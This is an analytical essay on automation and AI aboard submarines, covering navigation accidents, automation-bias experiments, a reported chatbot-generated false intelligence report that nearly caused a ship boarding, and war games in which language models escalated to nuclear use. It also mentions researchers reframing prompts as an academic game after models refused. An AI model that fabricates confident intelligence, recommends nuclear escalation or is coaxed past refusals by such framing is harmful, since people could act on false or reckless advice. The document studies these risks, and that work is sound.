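USS San Francisco, an American attack submarine, hit an underwater mountain southeast of Guam on 8 January 2005 while travelling at top speed about 160 metres down. The impact killed one sailor and injured nearly 100 others.

The Navy's investigation found that the mountain was missing from the chart the crew was steering by. Other charts aboard showed a hazard in the area, but the navigation team had not reviewed them properly or copied the warning onto the chart in use, both of which Navy rules required. According to press reports at the time, a depth reading four minutes before the impact showed about 1,800 metres of water. At an assumed 30 knots, the boat would have travelled about 3.7 kilometres in those four minutes, far enough to reach a mountain that rises steeply from the deep seabed.

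USS Connecticut, also an attack submarine, struck an uncharted underwater mountain in the South China Sea on 2 October 2021, injuring eleven sailors. The Navy still concluded that the crew could have prevented the accident. Investigators blamed errors in planning, watchkeeping and risk management. The team that prepared the route had failed to mark at least ten hazards near the collision site. The watch also saw shallower depth readings than it expected and did not react strongly enough.

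In both accidents the charts were incomplete, and people failed to use other information they had. Software could do some of this neglected work well. Without advanced AI, it could compare every chart aboard in seconds and mark each disagreement, and it could sound an alarm whenever the measured depth was less than the charted depth. On San Francisco, comparing the charts would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

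A program that found the fastest safe route on the main chart would have steered San Francisco into the same mountain. It might even have made the accident more likely, because a route plotted on a screen does not show how little anyone has surveyed the water beneath it. Large parts of the seabed have never had a detailed survey, so a navigation program needs to treat a blank area as unknown rather than as deep water.

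Better sensors would have helped only if the crews had been willing to use them. Active sonar sends out sound and can detect an undersea mountain ahead of the boat, but an enemy can hear that sound. A navy that hands steering to software still has to decide how much noise the software may make to avoid running aground. If the navy forbids all noise, the software must rely on its charts or slow down.

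### Two missile submarines

HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic in early February 2009, while both were on patrol. France first announced that its boat had probably struck a shipping container. The two governments confirmed the collision after a British newspaper reported it. They said it happened at very low speed, injured no one and did not endanger nuclear safety. Neither has published a full investigation, so exactly where the boats collided and what each crew heard are still secret.

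The most likely explanation is that each submarine was too quiet for the other to detect. Both make as little noise as possible and listen for others without sending out sound. Their passive sensors apparently gave no useful warning in time. The charts were irrelevant, and no public arrangement required the two navies to keep their boats apart. It is unknown whether either crew misjudged a faint sound.

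A rough estimate shows how much the choice of patrol area matters. Treat the boats as drifting at random within an area A. The expected number of collisions per second is:

rate = w × v × f / A

Here w is the average width of the path in which the two hulls would touch, about 180 metres for boats of this length. The relative speed v is taken as 3 metres per second, and f, the chance that their depths overlap, as one in eight. If both boats spent all year in the same million square kilometres, they would collide about once in 500 years, or about once in five years if the area were 10,000 square kilometres.

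The speed, depths and areas are guesses, but the result depends in a simple way on the area. Two captains who look for the same quiet water raise the risk sharply. Software could raise it further if both navies used programs to choose the best hiding places from similar ocean data, because the programs might keep choosing the same ones.

The failure was more of procedure than of judgement. Better software for classifying sounds would have helped only if the microphones had picked up a sound to classify. The two governments could reliably prevent this by agreeing beforehand which parts of the ocean each would use, but that would mean telling an ally roughly where their nuclear-armed submarines were.

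### The Chinese ship that CNN reported on

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

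An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which relayed CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence format and sent them out.

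Four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

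All of this rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

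Accounts differ on how the chatbot got the classified material. According to Report, it drew on secret intelligence in government holdings, so it may have searched for the material itself. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it the material. The difference matters because retrieving the wrong records would require a different fix from misreading the right ones.

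TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unknown who, if anyone, checked the report before it circulated. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the officials found the error. A human check did stop the operation, but outsiders cannot tell whether a rule required that check or someone happened to be suspicious.

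Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, but the officers who planned the boarding trusted a familiar kind of document and may not have known that a machine was involved.

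The second use of AI therefore contributed to the harm by making a chatbot's answer look like the work of a trained analyst, without adding any evidence about the cargo. A note on the report about how the analyst had identified the cargo might have prompted the deeper check before any aircraft took off.

A submarine crew would have had less chance of catching such a mistake. Officials ashore could go back to the original intelligence, but a boat keeping radio silence receives a short conclusion and cannot ask where it came from. If the same false report had reached an attack submarine as a warning about a nearby ship, the captain could have compared it only with his own sensor readings, and sonar cannot detect what is inside a cargo container. Officials ashore therefore have to check such a report before they send it.

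### What single cases can show

The B-59 incident shows that a captain can mistake a signal for the start of a war, and the incident with the Chinese ship shows that a chatbot's error can reach an armed operation even with people involved at every step. Neither incident shows how often such errors happen.

The famous nuclear incidents, Petrov's among them, are also a biased sample, because wrong decisions are less likely to leave a record. Suppose officers make the right decision with probability p, that every right decision enters the record, and that a wrong one does so with probability q. The share of right decisions in the record is then:

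p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If officers are right half the time, and every right decision but only a fifth of wrong ones leave a usable record, about 83% of the recorded decisions will be right. If no wrong decision leaves a record, the figure is 100%, whatever the officers' ability. The B-59 case is slightly less extreme, because one nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a war that ended all research into the incident.

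Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides good decisions as well as bad ones. The B-59 story took more than 30 years to reach the public, and other crews may have lost contact in calmer conditions, followed their procedures and returned with nothing notable to report. CNN learned of the Chinese ship only because several people chose to talk.

Accident reports make navigators look worse than they are. A submarine damaged in a grounding has to return to port, where people see it and the Navy investigates, but a crew that passes 50 metres above an uncharted mountain may never find out. This bias is nearly the opposite of the one in accounts of nuclear near misses, which may make officers look better than they are.

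A fair comparison between crews and software must also include uneventful cases, which are hard to count. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the American defence department used its GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Dividing the one known near miss by the number of prompts would give a tiny but meaningless error rate, because nobody has said that the analyst used GenAI.mil, most prompts presumably had nothing to do with intelligence, and the count leaves out errors that no one noticed.

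## Experiments on automation, workload and escalation

An experimenter can plant an error in a machine and count how many people notice it, including in uneventful cases that never appear in accident records. Psychologists have done this in simulated submarine control rooms. Political scientists have asked members of the British parliament how they would respond to an automated nuclear threat, and other researchers have had language models (text-generating programs such as ChatGPT) play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. None of the studies involved real danger, which matters more for some than for others.

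### Tracking ships with and without help

The watch in a submarine's control room spends much of its time on track management, identifying nearby vessels and working out where they are and where they are going. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants did a simplified version of this job on a simulator. They monitored each vessel's position and heading, classified it, marked the point where it would pass closest to their own boat, and dived when they had to.

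Some participants worked without help. Software recommended classifications to a second group (in the loop) and carried out the classifications itself for a third (on the loop). Late in the task, the software made mistakes with both of these groups.

Both kinds of automation reduced workload. Recommendations improved people's classifications but made them worse at the tasks the software did not help with, perhaps because reading and weighing advice takes attention. Automatic classification was perfect until the failure, and the people using it did the other tasks as well as people with no automation and knew as much about the vessels around them.

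But people on the loop were less likely to notice when the software went wrong, and immediately after the failure their classifications were less accurate than those of people who had never had any help. They did as well as anyone once they went back to working by hand, so the errors came from the delay in realising they needed to switch, not from a loss of skill.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, like the analyst who passed on a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when a sonar operator assumes that an unmarked contact must be harmless.

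A navy choosing between the two designs has to consider how often the software errs and how often people catch it. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the operator catches a share d of its errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is:

e × (1 − d)

Suppose software that only gives advice is wrong 2% of the time and operators catch 70% of its mistakes. Errors then get through in 0.6% of cases. If operators catch only 40% once the software acts by itself, the software must be wrong no more than 1% of the time to keep that rate. These figures are invented, but they show why a navy has to test the software and the operator together instead of judging a system by the software's accuracy alone.

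### Whether a lighter workload improves supervision

In the tracking experiment, automatic classification reduced people's workload, but they did not use the spare attention to check the classifications. This contradicts the simplest version of an argument often made for more automation in control rooms, that a less busy crew will be better rested and have more attention to spare for supervising the machines.

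Psychologists call a broader version of this problem the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. More automation was associated with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance when people had to take over. The tracking experiment fits only part of this pattern, since automatic classification did not reduce awareness.

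Griffiths and her colleagues at the University of Western Australia ran their own test with 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. Like submarine tracking, the job involves projecting where two moving objects will be and deciding whether they will come too close. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same height. For the other half, it moved conflicting aircraft apart by itself. Over three half-hour sessions, it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, which the students had to catch.

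Both groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, but the students with automatic software took about 12 seconds longer. That delay would usually matter little to a submarine drifting slowly in open water, but a 50-knot torpedo covers about 310 metres in that time. The students who only had highlighting, however, more often intervened when two aircraft were not going to conflict.

The difference in workload between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, but workload still mattered. In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft, Jooste and colleagues (2018) had tested whether changes in a person's workload predict changes in that person's performance. Griffiths and colleagues asked a similar question about recovery from failures. Griffiths's team paused the simulation every three minutes and had the students rate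 their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the software from 1 to 10.

When a student's workload was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to catch the next missed conflict. When their fatigue was one point above average, they were 1.40 times less likely to. Such figures normally refer to odds in this kind of analysis. If they do here, a student who usually catches 80% of missed conflicts would catch about 70% when workload is one point higher, and about 74% when fatigue is one point higher.

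Busy people supervise worse, which partly supports the case for lighter workloads. The results are consistent if removing other demands on a person's attention helps, but removing the person from the judgment that needs checking does harm. Some of these links are uncertain, though. In the team's previous experiment with the same automatic software, workload made no difference and rising trust slowed people down. In the new one, rising trust was associated with catching more failures. A navy could not yet rely on trust ratings to detect when an operator has stopped supervising properly.

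A ship-simulator experiment tests more directly what people do with spare attention. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) had people navigate a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic, by hand or with an autopilot, under low or high workload. The researchers interrupted participants with questions about what was going on around the ship. High workload and the autopilot each reduced awareness, and the two effects added together. If people with little to do had used the time to watch what the autopilot was doing, it should have reduced their awareness less than it reduced busy people's, but the reduction was about the same.

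*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review, describes a route-planning experiment in which people performed better with an automatically proposed path than with one they had chosen, but knew less about their situation. A submarine's navigator who accepts a proposed route may likewise not know which charts the program used.

These findings suggest that software should take over tasks that compete for an operator's attention, such as copying hazards from one chart to another, while sonar operators keep classifying at least some contacts themselves. This would probably reduce crew size less than full automation would.

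### Crews rather than individuals

On a real submarine, several people contribute to each judgment about a contact. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a University of Southampton study of crews tracking contacts while submerged, criticises earlier tracking experiments for treating the task as individual work. When one operator misses an error, a colleague may catch it or repeat it.

The Southampton group built a simulated control room to study whole teams. Roberts (2019) describes it as a cheap simulator of medium realism that has been used with experts and non-experts. The group wanted evidence for designing future control rooms, including how to configure the team and how equipment should help team members communicate.

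*Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control* compared three operations: returning to periscope depth, working close to shore, and tracking a contact while submerged. It mapped each operation as three networks, showing who talked to whom, which tasks depended on which, and what information people used. The networks differed significantly with the type of operation and with how demanding it was.

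A program that works well in one operation may disrupt another. For example, a navy that tested its tracking software only with crews that stayed deep would not know how the software affected a return to periscope depth, when the crew must be confident that no ship is overhead.

In *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, Michailovs (2019) explained that the sonar console showed a contact's bearing and how fast that bearing was changing, but the console used to work out the contact's course did not show the rate of change. The sonar operator's notes on speed and type also stayed on the sonar console. The team of Australian defence scientists designed integrated displays that gave each operator the information they needed, whoever had produced it, and set out to test whether the displays improved awareness, workload and team performance.

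Operators with such displays would no longer have to ask a colleague and wait for the answer, but they could also lose a chance to notice errors. If a sonar operator or a program labels a warship as a merchant vessel, an integrated display shows everyone the mistake at once. Colleagues might catch it sooner, or they might all assume the label is correct. A note on where the label came from would help, as it would with the report on the Chinese ship.

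RINA's *You can't just add autonomy*, an opinion piece about future submarines, argues that designers should plan from the start for people and software to work as a team, because autonomous software is moving into core control and combat functions, where it filters data, makes predictions and influences decisions. The experiments support this advice, because the same software had different effects depending on what it left the operator to do.

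### British politicians and an automated nuclear threat

Control-room experiments test how well people supervise a machine. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested a reason a government might give up supervision altogether: an opponent may find an automated threat easier to believe, because a human leader who threatens nuclear war can always change their mind. They borrow the strategist Thomas Schelling's comparison of such contests to two drivers heading straight at each other, where one can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

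British respondents in one experiment imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They all first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second version they read, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. Some respondents were told that Putin kept control of the launch, and others that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected missiles or strike aircraft.

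The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56% did, and support for the NATO attack fell from 54% to 45%. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed the NATO attack, compared with 11% of the Putin group.

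That version included a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence for a second experiment, which they ran with about 1,060 people in February 2024. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its additional effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put the scenario to 117 members of parliament. Each one read both explicit versions, in random order.

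| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to the NATO attack, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia launches by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians thought Russia was almost equally likely to carry out either nuclear threat, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support the attack when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the politicians less certain of their estimates, or given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

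The evidence for this last effect is fairly weak, and the effect is too small to base nuclear strategy on. It was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if automation made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz tested only for an increase, which is defensible because they had registered their prediction in advance, but allowing for a change in either direction would roughly double the p-value to 0.08.

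A hypothetical scenario can isolate the effect of one changed detail, which is almost impossible with real crises, but it cannot reproduce days of argument with generals, allies and lawyers. This scenario also removed the main practical obstacle to such a threat, which is persuading the opponent that it is in place. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

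Handing decisions to software on a submarine would be a particularly poor way to convince an enemy that its opponent can no longer back down, because the enemy cannot inspect the software and a crew keeping radio silence cannot demonstrate it.

The experiment also concerned a threat to start a nuclear war over a conventional attack, while most proposals for automation concern retaliation after a nuclear one. Threats to retaliate are probably already easier to believe, so automation may add less to them. Explicit threats also had drawbacks, making the British public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

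### Language models as national leaders

Researchers were running war games with language models by 2024. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the main studies. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

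In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

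| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. The percentages fit a total of 14 for each model, if both sides count when a model plays itself. On that count, 32 of 42 sides used tactical nuclear weapons, or about three quarters. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, and only one of them, played by Gemini, chose it. (In 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, but that is not the rate of nuclear use.)

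The other two cases resulted from the simulation's accident rule, which had a small probability of replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Only the affected side knew when this happened. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes list both cases as choices of all-out war, although he explains in the main text that they were accidents. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

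Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, a test without a deadline could miss how a model behaves when it is about to lose, which is the situation a captain would be in if he consulted it believing he was about to lose his boat.

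No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The threats were not very effective, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

### Prompts, stakes and realism

Payne assigned the models roles in these crises, and the instructions described one state's leader as unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictable reputation was an asset, it was partly repeating its instructions. In at least one scenario, the side with growing power was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne attributes strategic personalities to the models, but the behavior of a model given the role of a reckless leader may mainly show that it can play that role.

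The rules of a game can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium". Only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds of escalation themselves and asked nine models to choose only the last move. Only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

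A rational player who cared only about winning would launch under those rules, so the number of launches is weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. The effect of language is more informative because the strategic situation stayed the same. The researchers presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This framing removed a safeguard that might operate in practice and showed how easily a user could do the same.

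Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis, and the team made real states the decision-makers. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The options in the escalation scenarios were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

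Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These rates are far lower than Payne's, partly because a single question gives a model one chance to use nuclear weapons, while Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns. A 2% chance on each of 16 independent turns would give about a 28% chance of at least one use of nuclear weapons.

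The answers also varied when a prompt was repeated. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who already favours escalation could therefore repeat the question until the model recommends a nuclear option. If a model does so one time in five, a person who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation.

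A navy could reduce this variation by configuring the model to always pick its most likely response, but its advice could still be bad. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' answers varied more with the country making the decision than with the pressure it faced. Averaged over all the models, nuclear threats and use together made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear policies.

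Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that a model is more dangerous than an officer. Human players also face no real consequences in a war game and may take risks they would avoid in real life. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, which is more useful on this point, but their game had no nuclear options.

These studies are better evidence against trusting a model's advice unchecked than against using models at all. Jensen and colleagues worry that decision aids that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal, but the danger would depend on how officers used the suggestions. Control-room experiments measure how people handle faulty advice about ships, while the war games measure what models advise about escalation. A fuller test would give trained officers the models' advice, including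 some bad recommendations, and record which ones they rejected.

### Months into a patrol

In the air traffic experiment, the software failed in one case out of five, so the students had good reason to distrust it within the first half hour. Software at sea should fail much less often, and people may become worse at catching its failures as a result. Suppose a program classifies 50 contacts a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The crew would see no mistakes on nearly two out of three 90-day patrols.

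The rarity of threats is already a problem for people who search for them in sonar images of the seabed. They often go through whole sets of data without finding one, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Its title refers to metacognition, people's judgment of their own thinking. A tired operator could find fewer threats without realising it, or feel less reliable than they are. The first would be worse on a submarine, because the operator might see no reason to ask for help.

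The students in the air traffic experiment worked for a few hours and could earn a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for doing well. A British missile submarine's crew stands six-hour watches for months, and a bad mistake could sink the boat. The danger might keep the crew alert, and their training might help them spot errors that a student would miss, but months of broken sleep and uneventful watches would make both harder. Griffiths and colleagues call for further tests with experts and more realistic equipment.

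The war games leave out the defining problem for a cut-off submarine, which is the lack of new information. In Payne's simulation, each side learned after every turn what the other had done, even if it could not tell whether an action was accidental. A captain who has lost contact may learn nothing for days. A model that escalates when it faces a deadline might also escalate when it receives no information, or it might wait indefinitely. Games that give players regular updates cannot show which it would do.

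A navy could study some of this at sea. British crews already receive drill launch orders, and the boat's software could similarly give them an occasional false classification. The navy could record how long the watch takes to notice in the first week and again in the twelfth. Someone aboard would have to know about each false classification so that the drill did not cause a collision. A navy would learn more about its own crews this way than by testing any number of students, but it would almost certainly keep the results secret.

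## Automation and AI aboard crewed submarines

The Soviet navy's Project 705 nuclear-powered submarines, which NATO called the Alfa class, were an early test of how far machinery could replace a crew. In the 1970s, one went to sea with about 30 people aboard, when a comparable Western boat carried about 100. Today's missile submarines carry three to five times as many people as an Alfa did. They also carry a great deal of software, most of which calculates and displays information. The newest AI tools are largely trials, competition entries and proposals.

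### The Alfa class

Designers in Leningrad began work around the end of 1958 on a small, very fast submarine for hunting other submarines. They meant to automate every ship control function and to crew the boat with nine officers and three warrant officers. The Naval Submarine League's *ALFA CLASS* describes the finished boat, the Alfa, which one helmsman steered with two joysticks. A display above his panel showed where the boat would end up if the crew immediately did everything possible to reverse its current manoeuvre. He needed the display because, at 41 knots with the bow 10 degrees down, an Alfa would go from 350 metres, the bottom of its operating range, to its test depth of 400 metres in about 14 seconds.

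One engineer usually ran the reactor and the turbines, and could do much of this with a single wheel-like controller. Another managed the ballast, pumps and compressed air. From a nearby panel, he could also seal the hatches between compartments and fight damage, watching the empty compartments on closed-circuit television. A computer called Akkord linked the sonar to the torpedo controls and prepared settings for attacking three targets in quick succession. Machinery loaded the torpedoes, while a petty officer stood by in case it failed.

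The torpedo loader operated with a person on the loop, meaning that someone supervised it and could intervene. Akkord prepared an attack, and the display only gave the helmsman information. The automation mainly let one officer do work that had taken several sailors. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it chose where to go or what to attack.

In 1961 the designers of the Alfa class reassessed the workload and increased the planned crew from 12 to 18. The first boat had a crew of 27, and after its trials three warrant officers and a petty officer in the torpedo room were added, for a total of 31. Covert Shores' *ALFA Class submarine* gives slightly different figures, 16 planned and 32 in service. An encyclopaedia article, *Alfa-class submarine*, attributes some of the growth to the new electronics, which the navy expected to fail and wanted people aboard to monitor.

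Even the larger crew could not do many maintenance jobs at sea. According to Covert Shores, the navy therefore kept the Alfas in port most of the time and sent them out at high speed to intercept enemy ships. Even in port, the navy struggled to keep them in service, according to Warrior Maven's *Russia's Alfa Attack Submarine Was Ahead of Its Time*.

But much of that trouble came from the reactor. It was cooled by a molten mix of lead and bismuth, which solidified below 125°C and ruined the reactor, as happened on the first boat in 1972. A crew of 100 would have had the same problem with the coolant. The Alfa is therefore stronger evidence that a small crew can repair little than that automation causes breakdowns.

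In 1963 or 1964 the designers also proposed a version of the Alfa with a row of ballistic missiles inserted into its hull, but the Soviet Union never built it. The idea of a very small crew came back in 2016, when an unnamed defence industry source told the news agency TASS that Russian military leaders were considering nuclear submarines with sharply reduced crews, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Navy Looking at Ways to Reduce the Crew Size* (2016).

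### How much automation has saved on missile submarines

| Class | Published crew | Missile tubes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | 159 | 20 in use | In service |
| Columbia (US) | 155 | 16 | Under construction |
| Vanguard (UK) | 132 to 135 | 16 | In service |
| Dreadnought (UK) | About 130 | 12 | Under construction |
| Borei (Russia) | 107 | 16 | In service |

According to the US Navy's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines*, the Columbia class will need 15 officers, the same as the Ohio class, and 140 enlisted sailors instead of 144. The total crew is 2.5% smaller, but the Columbia class also has four fewer working missile tubes and a new electric propulsion system, so automation could account for all of the reduction or none of it.

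Britain cut crew size more when it replaced its Polaris submarines with the Vanguard class than it seems set to with the Dreadnought class. FAS's *Vanguard Class SSBN* puts the Vanguard's crew at 132, against 149 on the Polaris submarines, although it is about twice their size. Better machinery and controls must have helped, since a bigger boat would otherwise tend to need more people. Rolls-Royce's *Celebrating 50 years* gives about 135 for the Vanguard class, and official guidance in *Types of UK Royal Navy submarine* gives 130 for Dreadnought, a reduction of two to five people depending on which Vanguard figure is used. HMS Vengeance sailed on its 217-day patrol with about 140, so the number aboard can vary by more than this apparent reduction.

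Automation could still reduce the crew slightly. With two watches, each post in the control room needs at least two people, so removing one helmsman's seat would reduce the crew by two, and removing two seats would reduce it by four.

Russia's reported crew reduction is the most striking and the least reliable. The National Interest's *Russia's Borei-Class Submarines Run Silent and Could Kill Millions* gives a crew of 107 for the Borei and 160 for the older Typhoon class. But the Typhoon is twice as large, at 48,000 tons, and crew per thousand tons rose from 3.3 on the Typhoon to 4.5 on the Borei. The smaller hull could explain the whole reduction, and no official Russian figures are available to check these numbers.

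### Repairs, fires and floods

A missile submarine must stay at sea for months, so it could not operate like the Alfa, which made quick dashes from port. Suppose a boat has 1,000 pieces of equipment, each of which fails on average once every five years, and one failure in 20 is serious, meaning that it ends the voyage unless someone repairs it. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the voyage without a serious failure is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of serious failures.

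| Length of voyage | Failures to expect | Chance of no serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3 | 87% |
| 90 days | 49 | 8% |
| 217 days | 119 | 0.3% |

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how the chance of finishing a mission without a breakdown falls exponentially with its length. A boat whose crew cannot make repairs might complete most five-day interceptions but almost no full patrols. More automation would also add sensors, motors and computers, each of which can fail. Spare units that switch on automatically help until they run out or a single fault disables both the main unit and its spare.

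The US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, a small surface warship with a reduced crew, also had too few people for maintenance and repairs at sea, according to The National Interest's *The Alfa-Class Was Russia's ‘Race Car’ Submarine (With One Special Feature)*.

Dealing with a fire or flood takes even more people, all at once. Some must fight the fire, carry hoses and breathing equipment, treat the injured and relieve exhausted colleagues, while others keep the boat level and the reactor safe. A crew of 130 in two watches has about 65 people off duty when an alarm sounds, whereas an Alfa, with 31 aboard and eight on watch, had 23. The Alfa's engineer could shut hatches from his panel, but a fire that burns through a cable may disable both the camera and the valve, and then someone has to enter the compartment.

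A crew on patrol also has to manage without outside help, and off-duty sonar operators double as firefighters. Even if a navy automated sonar and steering perfectly, it might still need most of the same people.

### From steering to torpedoes

| Task | Example | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and depth | Dreadnought's control system | Acts | Under construction |
| Navigation | Inertial navigation | Calculates and displays the position | In service |
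| Sonar classification | SensorMAX | Recommends a label | On trial with helicopters |
| Target tracking | Combat system computers | Estimates course, speed and range | In service |
| Fire control | Akkord, on the Alfa | Prepares weapon settings | Retired |
| Maintenance | Small language models for reactors | Recommends a repair | Proposed |
| Planning | A sailor's noise forecast | Forecasts | Built; no public evidence of use at sea |

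Sailors called planesmen steer the Vanguard boats by hand, with control sticks like an aircraft's. Keeping 16,000 tonnes level this way is demanding, according to the Royal Navy's *Dreadnought-class submarines to get 'fly-by-wire' technology* (2021). On the Dreadnought class, computers will replace the manual input and manage heading, pitch, depth and buoyancy. *Flight control technology set to dive underwater for marine mobility*, by the manufacturer BAE Systems, compares the system's safety and reliability to those of modern airliners, but this has not yet been proven at sea. The funding announced in the Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026) is meant to take the first boat through sea trials and into service early next decade.

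If the system works like those on aircraft, an officer will still choose the depth, and the computer will move the control surfaces to reach it. This should be among the easier jobs to automate, because the computer can measure within seconds whether the boat is responding correctly.

Navigation gives much slower feedback. An inertial system measures the boat's accelerations and adds them up, first into a speed and then into a position, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 10⁻⁵ metres per second squared, about a millionth of gravity, puts the position off by about 65 metres after an hour, though the error behaves in a more complicated way over longer periods. The crew cannot feel this error, so they have to compare the result with something outside the boat, such as the shape of the seabed or a satellite fix taken through a mast. They depend almost completely on the software to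 know where the boat is, even though it does not control where the boat goes.

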